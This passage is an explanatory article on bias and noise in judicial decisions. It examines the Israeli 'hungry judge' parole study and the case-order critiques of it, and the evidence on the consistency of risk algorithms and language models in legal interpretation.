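# The hungry judge dispute and the evidence on noise in human and algorithmic decisions

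## What noise is and how it is measured

At a parole hearing, a judge or board decides whether a prisoner may leave prison before the sentence ends, usually under supervision. A 2011 study of Israeli hearings reported that favourable rulings became rarer the longer the judges had gone since their last meal break. The finding became a standard argument for letting algorithms assist or replace judges. The question is whether algorithms, which do not get hungry, decide more consistently than judges as a result.

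The machines in the dispute are mostly risk scores and language models. A risk score is a number that a fixed statistical formula calculates from facts about a person to estimate, for example, the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a system that Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues built for bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses facts that the judge also has at the hearing, such as the criminal record and the current charge, to predict whether the defendant will flee or offend. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answers by repeating such predictions. The prompt is the text that a user gives it, such as a case file with an instruction to decide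 whether to grant parole.

### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and Sunstein gave the subject its vocabulary in their 2021 book *Noise*. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book, uses teams at a shooting range to explain bias and noise. One team is biased because its shots land close together but well to one side of the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots scatter widely around the centre with no lean in any direction, which makes that team noisy. A team can also be both biased and noisy.

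Bias is the average error of a set of judgments in one direction, and noise is unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that nobody wants all film reviewers to be alike; he is concerned with variation in organisations that mean to speak with one voice. Psychologists also use "bias" for a mental habit that leads people into error. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, point out that this kind of habit adds to statistical bias when everyone shares it, and to noise when it differs from person to person.

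The two components combine in what the book calls the error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error, a common measure of overall inaccuracy, is the average of the squared errors in a set of judgments. It equals bias² + noise², where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Each error is the sum of the bias *b*, which all the judgments share, and a remainder *n*, which varies between judgments. The square of that sum is *b*² + 2*bn* + *n*². Because the remainders average to zero, averaging the squares removes the middle term and leaves *b*² plus the average of *n*², which is the variance, or noise².

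In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes a kitchen renovation whose length everybody underestimates, but by different amounts. Suppose the work takes 10 weeks and two people guess 9 and 7. Their errors are −1 and −3, so the mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The bias, or average error, is −2, and its square contributes 4. Each guess is one week from the average guess of 8, so noise² contributes the other 1. If both people had guessed 8, there would have been no noise, but the mean squared error would still have been 4.

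Errors in opposite directions add to this sum instead of cancelling out. If one prison sentence is two years too long and another is two years too short, the average is right, but both errors count in full. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's conclusion that reducing noise lowers overall error as much as reducing bias by the same amount.

### Why noise needs no right answer

Noise in court decisions can be measured even though the correct decision is rarely known. Kahneman and his co-authors illustrate this by asking the reader to picture the targets from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. The reader could not tell which of the two tight groups was accurate, but could still see that the other groups were scattered. Similarly, one can measure how much physicians disagree about a patient's diagnosis without knowing the correct diagnosis.

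Disagreement is evidence of error, at least where a right answer exists. If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement proves much less, since both may have made the same mistake. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* likewise cautions that a lack of noise in the courtroom does not imply a lack of error.

The error equation applies to fewer judgments than the measurement of noise does, because it requires a true value. Hai-Jew notes that the book therefore does not apply it to evaluative judgments, which no fact can settle. Parole involves both predictive and evaluative judgments. Whether a prisoner will reoffend is a prediction, which can be checked only if the prisoner is released. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* gives the example of a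 doctor who judges one treatment better than another and can never observe what the alternative would have done. Whether the prisoner has served long enough is an evaluation, so one can say how much two judges differ but not which of them is closer to the right answer.

### Level noise and pattern noise

System noise is the total variation in how one institution's decision-makers would treat the same case. Part of it is level noise, which arises because some judges are more severe on average than others. The rest is pattern noise, which arises because judges rank or weigh particular cases differently: a judge may be harsh in general and yet relatively gentle with white-collar crime. These parts also add up as squares:

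system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

A small example shows the arithmetic. Two judges each sentence the same two defendants.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| Judge B | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Case average | 6 years | 8 years | 7 years |

In case 1, each sentence is 2 years from the case average of 6, so the variance is 4. In case 2, the judges agree, so the variance is 0. The mean within-case variance is therefore 2, and system noise is its square root, about 1.4 years. The difference between the two case averages is not part of system noise, because different cases may well deserve different sentences.

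Level noise is calculated from the right-hand column. Judge A averages 6 years and judge B averages 8, each one year from the overall average of 7, so level noise squared is 1.

Pattern noise is measured by comparing the actual sentences with those the judges would have given if they differed only in severity. Judge A would then sentence one year below the case average every time and judge B one year above it, which gives 5 and 7 years in case 1, and 7 and 9 in case 2. Each actual sentence differs from these figures by one year. Judge A is a year lower than expected in case 1 and a year higher in case 2, and judge B is the reverse. The average squared difference is 1, and adding the 1 from the judges' difference in severity gives the total of 2. Case 2 contributes to both components even though the judges agree on it, because judge A's general leniency and relative harshness towards that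 defendant happen to offset each other.

### Occasion noise, and why the judge must see the case twice

Judge A's low sentence in case 1 has at least two possible explanations. Judge A may hold a settled view of this sort of case and would give 4 years on any day of the week. Or judge A may have been in a good mood that morning. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's treatment of the same case at different times, for instance through mood or fatigue. The book counts it within pattern noise, so a fuller version of the equation reads:

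system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Hunger would belong in the last term, because the same prisoner would fare differently at different hours. If hunger made judges refuse more often overall, it would also add to bias.

The table above has only one sentence for each judge and case, so it cannot separate a judge's settled view from a passing mood. Statisticians call this confounding, and it affects studies of machines too. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which concerns automated essay scoring, both collected one observation per cell, so neither could separate the most detailed interaction in its design from residual error.

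Now suppose that both judges sentence both defendants again some months later, having forgotten the first round. If all four sentences are the same as before, the measured occasion noise is zero, and the leniency in case 1 looks like judge A's considered view. But judge A might give 8 years in that case this time, while the other three sentences are unchanged. Half the squared difference between a judge's two answers, averaged over all judges and cases, estimates the occasion variance. Here that is 16/2 = 8 in one cell and 0 in the other three, for an average of 2, which is as large as the total squared system noise in the first round. The first round's level noise would also be suspect, because with only two cases a single unusually low sentence noticeably lowers a judge's average. Over hundreds of cases, such variations largely cancel out in the judges' averages, but they remain in the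 pattern term if each judge sees each case only once.

It is hard to get an independent second judgment of the same case from the same person. People who recognise a problem tend to repeat their earlier answer, both to save effort and to stay consistent, so a test that doesn't guard against this will understate occasion noise. Leaving time between the two judgments helps. Kahneman and his co-authors report one such comparison, in which software developers estimated the same task on two different days and each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

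### How a noise audit works

In a noise audit, several decision-makers judge the same cases independently so that researchers can measure how much their judgments vary. Kahneman recommends giving the same realistic case to people who do interchangeable work, such as the judges of one court, and asking each for a precise answer, preferably a number.

Independence is the condition that organisations most easily break. If the boss speaks first at a meeting, the others drift towards the boss's answer, which hides their disagreement without improving their judgment. When an investment firm had its analysts value the same company separately, the valuations of any two analysts differed by 44% on average, which surprised the firm's leaders.

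Many legal decisions are yes or no, and the table for such decisions holds ones and zeros. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) give the example of magistrates who all review the same bail applications in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. Each row is a magistrate, each column is a defendant, and a 1 means release. If the magistrates all agreed, every column would be all ones or all zeros. A row's average is the share of defendants that magistrate would release, and level noise is the standard deviation of these averages.

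Some studies report a reliability coefficient instead of the spread itself. These coefficients compare variation between cases with variation from other sources, so they depend on the choice of cases as well as on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated an automated marker with a fixed error rate of 4.72%. One common coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A court that audited itself on nearly identical cases could get a poor coefficient even if its judges were reasonably consistent, so a spread in years or percentage points is harder to misread.

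### Real cases assigned by lot

An audit uses judges' time on decisions that nobody will carry out, and reading a case summary is different from hearing the case. Many courts already assign real cases to judges at random. In *Randomization in Adjudication*, Samaha (2009) gives as one justification for this practice that it continues a natural experiment on judicial behaviour. With enough cases, each judge gets a similar mix, so a large difference in outcomes must come from the judges. In one study of American asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%.

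The lottery mainly reveals level noise, because no two judges decide the same case. If one judge grants 30% of applications and another grants 50%, they could disagree on anywhere from 20% of applicants to 80%, the higher figure applying if they favour entirely different people. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, examined what can be learned from cases that a single judge decides, and described the conclusions as objective but limited.

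Researchers often fill the gap by assuming, as Norris explains, that every judge sees the strength of a case perfectly and grants it if it clears that judge's own threshold. The stricter judge then refuses everyone whom the more lenient judge refuses, plus some others, and the disagreement in the example is exactly 20%. Norris instead assumes that judges perceive the strength of a case with some error, and defines a judge's inconsistency, as distinct from leniency, as the size of that error. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, used the several stages of the process to test the usual assumption and rejected it. Judges disagreed about at least 17% of appeals, although they approved only 14% on average. This minimum is two and a half times the estimate from existing methods.

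Occasion noise is harder still to measure from court records. A judge who refuses more applications late in the morning may be tired or may have weaker cases then, because randomly assigning cases to judges does not randomize the order in which each judge hears them. Much of the argument over the Israeli parole figures is about which explanation is right.

### What a fixed formula guarantees

A fixed formula gives the same output for the same input, so its occasion noise is zero. If a whole court follows one formula, there is no level or pattern noise either. Kahneman called this consistency the big advantage of algorithms over people at a 2018 conference, which Relihan reported in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*. But outputs can change if the formula changes, and the people who use it can still add noise. Two clerks may enter the same criminal record differently, and a judge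 who can override the score may do so on some days and not on others. Language models in their ordinary settings can give different outputs for the same input because they choose their words partly by chance.

A decision method can be free of noise and still be inaccurate, as a formula that refused parole to every prisoner would be. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, values algorithms because they eliminate noise, but warns that they can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs reflect it. Zhu's experiments with language models show that repeatability and error can coexist. In a pilot with 20 answers, two runs returned identical scores. On a later and harder set, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten claims each. It credited answers with absent claims 10.4% of the time and overlooked claims that were present 0.1% of the time. Errors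 that fall so heavily in one direction are bias, and repeating the runs will not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

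## Three positions on judges, machines and consistency

A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same case, whether or not the answer is right, and writers on courts disagree about how much this consistency matters. Reformers want courts to reduce noise, using algorithms if necessary. Some legal scholars reply that the best-known evidence for such reform is unsound. Others object that language models, the newest option, are too erratic to make decisions consistent.

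### The case for reducing noise

The reformers' main complaint is that noise is unfair. Nesterak gives the example of judges who sentence people for the same crime to a month, a year or seven years in prison. A defendant can lose years because of which judge was on duty. Hai-Jew quotes the book's explanation, "the unfettered discretion" that the law gives to judges and parole authorities. In his article on governing by algorithm, Sunstein treats unequal treatment and error as separate harms. Unequal treatment is a harm even when nobody knows the right sentence, because the person sentenced to seven years can object that someone else got one year for the same crime.

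The reformers also think there is more noise than people inside an institution suppose. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's actual performance, and that the rest is noise. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman says people neglect noise because it shows up only in statistics. A seven-year sentence can look sensible when read with the judge's reasons, and looks arbitrary only when compared with the sentences other judges gave for the same crime, which nobody in the courtroom sees.

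Hunger and mood have a smaller place in this argument than its reputation suggests. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) ask the reader to imagine a judge who decides differently in the morning and the afternoon, but only after describing two judges in one courthouse who sentence the same crime differently. In their newspaper essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), they called the effects of mood, fatigue and weather on sentencing "modest but detectable". Their summary for Next Big Idea Club, *Noise*, likewise says that a tired judge's decisions will differ somewhat from a rested judge's, but not completely. The publicity was less restrained. Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) introduced an extract from the book with the weather and football results, and the McKinsey interview includes the remark that it is worse to be a defendant on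 hot days.

Sunstein's main legal example is the bail algorithm, which does not involve hunger. In the lecture that the Blog of the APA published, he says the algorithm predicts better than judges do, and he attributes much of the difference to two stable errors that judges make. Under what he calls Current Offense Bias, judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. Under Mugshot Bias, they give the defendant's photograph more weight than the algorithm does, and are more likely to release people who look well-groomed. Neither error depends on when a judge last ate. To the extent that judges share these errors, they are bias rather than noise, so this part of Sunstein's case would hold even if fatigue had no effect on judges.

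Rules work in the same way as formulas but less completely, because a fixed range of sentences for an offence leaves judges some discretion, so they can still differ. Sunstein says in the lecture that even where algorithms beat people, they are usually not spectacularly better, and they cannot predict with certainty what will happen in an individual case.

Sunstein considers algorithms most useful where a person is likely to make a mistake and the algorithm is less likely to, according to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, likewise want public officials to compare a digital system with the people who now do the job, not with perfection. Sunstein says in Thought Economics' *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms* that if lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, the moral case for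 it starts to look "really strong".

This argument applies less well to language models, because they can answer the same question in different ways. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) accept that a model's answers can shift with the wording of the prompt or by chance. They defend the models on the grounds that human judgment also shifts, with mood, temperature, time of day and the cases just decided, and that a model's uncertainty can at least be measured. A lawyer can put one dispute to a model thousands of times in different words and count how often the verdict changes, which is impossible with a judge, who would remember the case.

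Arbel and Hoffman take their example from a critic, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 some 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal disputes. They calculate from his figures that the verdict flipped in at most 3% of the rewordings in two disputes, 2% to 9% in a third, and 28% to 52% in the other two. They consider this useful because a lawyer can learn from it when to distrust the model. They do not want models to replace judges. They propose that each side in a contract case submit a model's answer as evidence and disclose the model, version and prompt, so that the other side can run its own query and the judge can weigh both answers.

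### The objection to the hungry judge argument

Arbel and Hoffman cite the Israeli parole study first in their footnote on the things that sway human judges, although they also cite an objection to it. Chatziathanasiou (2022), a public-law researcher at the University of Münster, criticizes this use of the study in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*. He begins by noting that the study had 1,415 citations on Google Scholar by October 2021. He found references to it so routine in writing on AI and law that he calls them "AI lore".

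Chatziathanasiou's plainest example is the economist Jennifer Doleac's *Let Computers Be the Judge* (2017). Doleac replied to worries about biased algorithms that humans are biased too, and that judges are far less favourable just before lunch. Chatziathanasiou also finds the study cited in law journals, for instance in Tania Sourdin's *Judge v Robot?* (2018) and in a 2019 article by Mirko Bagaric, Dan Hunter and Nigel Stobbs whose subtitle includes the claim that algorithms "never tire". Policy papers cite it too, including a 2019 report on the New Zealand government's use of AI.

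He then asks how these texts use the study. Critics of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, worry that its scores may disadvantage some groups through data that correlate with race. They also complain that the company keeps the program's workings secret and that judges may rely on the scores too much. The texts use the hungry judge to answer all these objections at once, since almost any machine looks better than a judge whose hunger keeps people in prison.

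He argues that the study cannot support that claim because the effect is implausibly large, the order of the cases was probably not random, and ordinary scheduling could produce the same pattern. He concludes that, on this evidence, there is no hungry judge effect.

If Chatziathanasiou is right, the study leads lawmakers to the wrong remedy. Had Israel handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the study, he argues, it would have taken on the algorithm's risks without solving any real problem. He calls the reasoning behind such a reform "problem gerrymandering", which means describing a problem selectively so that a favoured solution seems to fit. He does not accuse everyone who cites the study of doing this on purpose, and notes that quite a few of them also discuss the risks of AI.

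He also worries about trust in the courts, whose independence depends on public support. In 2018 the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland cited the study in a Facebook post that called for putting judges on a diet so they would stop being soft on criminals.

Part of his article explains why lawyers believed the study. It appeared in a prestigious journal, and Kahneman, who had edited it for the journal, presented it the same year in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Legal scholars reasonably rely on such signals because they seldom have the training to notice that an effect is too big to be plausible. The result also confirmed what many people already thought. He would rather lawmakers wait for replications or a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, than base a reform on one paper.

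This leaves much of the reformers' case intact, as Chatziathanasiou acknowledges. He says that human bias may be a valid argument for automated decision aids, and he regards the research on how ideology affects judges, especially on the US Supreme Court, as robust. Because ideology is a lasting difference between judges, its effects would appear in an audit as level noise or stable pattern noise. Reformers could therefore cite this research without relying on the hungry judge study.

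### The objection that language models are arbitrary

Some enthusiasts say a machine judge would be predictable as well as tireless. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has written that dividing judicial power among many judges makes decisions less predictable, and that this problem goes away when a single AI can decide cases "without getting sleepy". In *Generative Misinterpretation*, published in January 2026, the law professors Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein quote this remark and argue that language models are not yet fit for judges to use in interpreting legal texts.

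They say that anyone who wants to use a model this way has to bridge two gaps. The reliability gap is about whether the method gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes a detail that should not matter. They compare current practice to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The epistemic gap is about whether the method measures what it is supposed to measure. A huge survey of breakfast-cereal buyers could produce a very stable average estimate of the temperature of the sun's surface, but it would measure only what the buyers believe. Similarly, a model might read a contract the same way every time without that reading matching what the words mean to the people who use them.

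A court could get repeatable answers by always using one model with one prompt and fixed settings, but this could make the answers harder to justify. Each of those choices would be arbitrary, and the court would have to explain why its chosen model's answer, and not another's, is the meaning of the contract.

Grimmelmann and colleagues test reliability mostly on examples from *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article by Arbel and Hoffman. They chose it because they consider it the most careful work of its kind. One example is a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the day either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman put the question to OpenAI's model davinci-003, which assigned a probability of 94.72% to "second" as the next word of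 its answer and 0.68% to "first".

OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. With everything else unchanged, its recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, favoured "first" by more than two to one. The phrasing of the answer also mattered. GPT-3.5 made "first" twice as likely as "second" when the sentence used "the … filing", but made "second" five times as likely as "first" when it used "the date of the … filing".

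Turning the question into multiple choice did not help. GPT-3.5 gave option A a 91% probability regardless of which filing was listed there, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet gave it 96% in one order and 94% in the other. OpenAI's later GPT-4 models seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but their answers changed with the names of the parties. GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing 18.3% of the time when Mark was paying Jennie and 49% when Jennie was paying Mark.

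In a 2024 insurance case, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. The answer was yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same two questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and got a no. They traced the difference to the wording of the first answer, which the program generates partly at random. Changes in that wording with no obvious bearing on trampolines affected the second answer. If the first answer's list of examples ended in "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of yes to no in the second answer rose by 71.4%. If the first answer contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio fell by 29.8%.

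The last example concerns technical choices that most lawyers would never see. After Hurricane Katrina, courts had to decide whether "flood" in an insurance policy covers man-made disasters. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, and comparing the lists for two expressions gives an estimate of how similar they are in meaning. Arbel and Hoffman did this with ten models and found natural and man-made causes mixed together in their distance from the policy's clause, which suggested that the word covers both. Grimmelmann and colleagues kept the data but changed two settings, the reference point for the comparison and the scaling of the results. With only the simpler scaling, the finding weakened. With only the new reference point, the finding failed Arbel and Hoffman's own quality check, a comparison with unrelated terms. With both changes, natural and man-made causes were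 no longer mixed together, and the conclusion reversed.

All these models are old by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The epistemic gap depends less on a model's age. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that no experiment can show that a model interprets correctly, because nobody has an independent record of the correct legal meaning to check it against.

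Arbel and Hoffman designed *Generative Gap Filling* to answer that. They took real contracts, hid one clause, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to pick the outcome from four options. The hidden clause supplied the right answer. Across three such disputes, ordinary readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers about 59% and six recent models 88%. The models also agreed with one another more than the human readers did.

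When the models agreed, they were not always right. On a further 119 contracts, where the models scored 87%, all six missed the same five. In one of the original disputes, over surplus bottles, 84 runs answered the main question correctly, but all 84 got a follow-up question about what price the manufacturer could charge wrong, and 81 of them chose the same wrong option. Arbel and Hoffman say that models lean towards customary terms. They had a model roughly classify the hidden clauses, and accuracy was 94% where the clause followed the usual market or legal rule and 60% where it departed from it. The method also works only where there is a clause to hide, and a parole board deciding whether someone has served long enough has no such text to check its decision against.

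There is also some doubt about what it means to measure a model's uncertainty. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that the 2024 article measured it in different ways. In one example the figure was "90%", which ChatGPT wrote in its reply, and in the prenuptial case it was the internal probability of a single word. The two kinds of figure can differ. Arbel and Hoffman now raise a similar problem with Choi's data and say that more work is needed. In one dispute, the verdict flips at least 28% of the time by one measure and at most 3.5% by another. A model's uncertainty may well be easier to study than a judge's, but so far the result depends heavily on the method.

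### Disagreement that serves a purpose

Some of the inconsistency that the dispute treats as a fault may not be one, because judges develop the law as well as apply it. When two judges read an unclear statute differently, each has to give reasons, and a higher court or the legislature can then choose between the readings. A formula that settled the point in the first case would be perfectly consistent but might produce a worse rule. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, whom Chatziathanasiou cites, makes the related argument that decisions like those in the parole study follow from features of the law itself, such as its indeterminacy, reasonable disagreement and a diverse judiciary.

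Arbel and Hoffman accept part of this. They draw on the legal theorist Robert Cover, who held that an interpretation becomes law only when somebody personally commits to it, and they reject a court that simply reads out a model's answer. They also cite an experiment in which people saw proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. Grimmelmann and colleagues likewise think a judgment gets its authority from the reasoning behind it, which a fluent text can imitate even if nobody has done that reasoning.

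The reformers can reply that they count only *unwanted* variation as noise. The objection applies to a judge who departs from colleagues for a stated reason that others can review, but not to one who is more lenient because the hearing falls on the judge's birthday, Hai-Jew's example of noise. The reformers can add that a rule need not stop the law from developing, since a court or legislature can change the rule openly and for everyone at once.

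This reply works well for occasion noise, which nobody defends, but less well for stable pattern noise. Suppose one judge regularly gives more weight to a prisoner's youth and another to remorse. They could seriously disagree about what parole is for, or they could just have different quirks, and a noise audit would measure the same spread in either case. Somebody has to make a legal and moral decision about which differences are unwanted before anyone can criticize the judges for the size of the spread.

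### Where the positions part

The positions differ first on whether, and how much, fatigue and hunger affect judges. The popular argument from hungry judges depends on a very large effect, while the reformers' case needs only a modest one. It also matters how much of all noise such effects account for. If most noise comes from lasting differences between judges, discrediting the parole study does little to weaken the reformers' case, and giving judges more breaks would not achieve much.

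They also disagree about whether consistency brings accuracy. Sunstein expects removing noise to reduce errors, which follows from the error equation as long as bias does not grow. Chatziathanasiou's worry about new risks and the epistemic gap both concern cases where bias might grow. Whether language models are consistent is a factual question. Grimmelmann and colleagues found that trivial changes could reverse verdicts, while Arbel and Hoffman found that newer models mostly agreed, including on some wrong answers.

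## The Israeli parole study and the objection about case order

The popular argument about hungry judges comes from one set of records. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that two Israeli parole boards made on 50 days over ten months. The boards served four major prisons and processed about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each board consisted of a judge and two advisers, a criminologist and a social worker. The rulings involved eight judges, who had an average of 22.5 years' experience.

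About 78% of the rulings were on parole itself. The rest were on smaller requests, such as removing a tracking device or moving to a different prison. The researchers classed 64.2% of all the rulings as unfavourable and the others as favourable. Almost half of the unfavourable rulings were postponements, which left the prisoner where he was until a review about a month later on average. The researchers excluded about five more cases a day in which the prosecutor and the defence had already agreed, because the judge approved every one.

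On an average day the judge decided about 23 cases and spent six minutes on each. The judge stopped twice to eat, once at around ten o'clock for a sandwich and fruit and once for lunch, which began between 12:46 and 2:10. The judge chose when to take these breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. The first session averaged about 8 cases and the second about 11, but the number varied from 2 to 28.

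### The fall within each session

A case's ordinal position is its place in the order of cases heard since the judge's last break, so the first case after lunch has position 1. The article's main graph plots the share of favourable rulings at each position. The share starts at about 65%, falls to nearly zero by the end of the session, and returns to about 65% after the break. All eight judges were more likely to rule for the prisoner at the start of a session than at the end.

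The "nearly zero" figure comes from the far end of the graph, where there are few cases because few sessions lasted that long. For this reason, the graph already leaves out the last 5% of the data from each session. The paper's supplement reports that the drop is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 when only 80% of the cases in each session are included. It also compares the first three and last three cases of a session among male prisoners who had a rehabilitation plan and no earlier imprisonment. Depending on how long the men had served, 52% to 63% of the early cases succeeded and 9% to 27% of the late ones did. Some of these groups had fewer than 20 men. The gap is still very large, but some late cases did succeed.

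To check whether the prisoners heard early simply differed from those heard late, Danziger and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a favourable ruling when the other recorded factors are held constant. The odds are the chance of a favourable ruling divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. They controlled for the severity of the crime on a seven-step scale, months served, previous imprisonments, whether a rehabilitation programme was waiting for the prisoner, sex, ethnicity, and which judge was sitting.

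The advantage of going early remained. In their first model, the odds of a favourable ruling for the first case of the day were 2.3 times those for an otherwise similar case from fourth place onwards in the same session. The first case after the snack had 2.9 times the odds, and the first case after lunch nearly 18 times. The pattern was less regular at the second and third positions. Of the nine early positions in the model, three showed no clear advantage, and the estimate for the third case after lunch was slightly negative. In a simpler model, each additional case in a session lowered the odds by about a fifth.

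The authors also considered whether judges have a daily quota of favourable rulings and refuse everyone once they have filled it. If so, a judge who had been generous in the morning should be stricter later. Instead, they found that a judge was more likely to rule favourably when a high share of the day's earlier rulings had been favourable.

### Depletion, food and rest

Danziger and colleagues propose an explanation based on mental depletion, the idea that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource. It is a version of decision fatigue, the hypothesis that making many decisions in a row changes or worsens the later ones. A depleted person takes the easy option, which is often to leave things as they are. They cite a study of German car buyers, who were more likely to accept the manufacturer's default features after making many other choices. For a parole board, the default is to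 keep the prisoner in prison.

In the records, refusing a request seems to take less work than granting one, which fits this account. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts ran to about 90 words, compared with 47.

The researchers did not measure hunger and had no record of the judges' blood sugar, mood or tiredness. They say they cannot tell whether the food or the rest made the difference, because every break included a meal. They "speculate" about depletion and write that their data only "suggest" that the break had an influence.

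One of the researchers' tests provides slight evidence against hunger as the explanation. When they put both the number of cases and the minutes of deliberation since the break into one model, only the number of cases mattered. Hunger should grow with time, however many cases the judge has decided. But the two measures are so closely correlated (0.72) that the test cannot separate their effects well, and the researchers call the result a hint.

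### Why the order of cases matters

All of this assumes that cases late in a session were as strong as early ones. If weaker cases tend to come last, late rulings will be harsher even if the judge is neither hungry nor tired.

Suppose a judge grants every strong case and refuses every weak one, regardless of the time or how hungry they are. The judge hears five cases in each of four sessions, and a clerk calls the strong cases first in every session.

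| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session A | strong | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| Session B | strong | strong | weak | weak | weak |
| Session C | strong | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Session D | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Share granted | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The share of favourable rulings falls from 75% to zero and returns to 75% when the next session begins. Overall the judge grants 7 cases in 20, or 35%, close to the rate in the real data. This judge has no occasion noise, even though the curve looks like fatigue followed by recovery. If the clerk shuffled the files instead, the expected share would be 35% at every position.

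Danziger and colleagues knew about this problem and argued that their queue was different. With rare exceptions, they say, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings and left by another door, so they could not learn that it was better to come after a break. The judge heard the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, and so could not time a break to put a promising case after it.

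They then looked for signs of sorting by calculating 20 correlations between measures of a case's position and the recorded facts about the prisoner. Nearly all were close to zero. Prisoners with more previous imprisonments came slightly later in the day, but not noticeably later within a session. People convicted of more serious crimes came slightly earlier, which should, if anything, have made the early rulings harsher.

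These checks rely on the facts recorded in the file, and most of those facts did not predict the rulings. Offence severity and months served had little effect in the main regressions. Having a rehabilitation programme had a large effect, but 98.3% of prisoners had one, so early and late prisoners could hardly differ on it. Only the number of previous imprisonments both varied much and reliably affected the outcome. Early and late prisoners could therefore match on all of these facts and still differ in the strength of their cases.

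The researchers also surveyed 23 lawyers and 16 board members. None of the lawyers named case order as an influence on the judge. Fifteen of the board members thought that order made no difference, and the other thought that a prisoner's chances improved as the session went on. These answers are good evidence that nobody was exploiting the effect, but weaker evidence that the order was unrelated to the strength of the cases, because an office custom could put weaker cases last without anyone noticing the consequences. Ten of the lawyers named the prisoner's behaviour in prison as an influence on the ruling, but the regressions contained no measure of it.

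### The letter from Weinshall-Margel and Shapard

In October 2011 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, printed a reply by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They had collected 227 further decisions from 12 hearing days. They had also asked participants in the hearings how the queue worked: three lawyers, a parole panel judge, and five employees of the prison service and the court administration.

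These people said that the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, then started on another prison. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Much as in the clerk example, hearing represented prisoners first would produce the decline in favorable rulings. Starting on a new prison after the meal would put represented prisoners first again, which would produce the recovery.

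The original account of the queue also leaves a gap. If a prisoner's place depends on when the lawyer arrives, the account doesn't explain what determines the place of a prisoner without a lawyer. According to the letter, prisoners had no lawyer in about a third of all cases. These prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

That difference is big enough to matter but too small to explain the whole graph. Even if the boards heard every represented prisoner before every unrepresented one, representation alone would lower the success rate only from 35% to 15% during a session. The published graph falls from about 65% to nearly zero. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard said that several factors contributed to the decline, so their case does not depend on lawyers alone, but the other factors would have to account for much of the decline.

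The 20-point difference also may not come entirely from having a lawyer. If judges become stricter as a session goes on, prisoners without lawyers will do worse partly because they go last. To separate the two effects, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard would have had to compare prisoners of the same kind at different places in the queue, but their data on 227 decisions did not include the case order.

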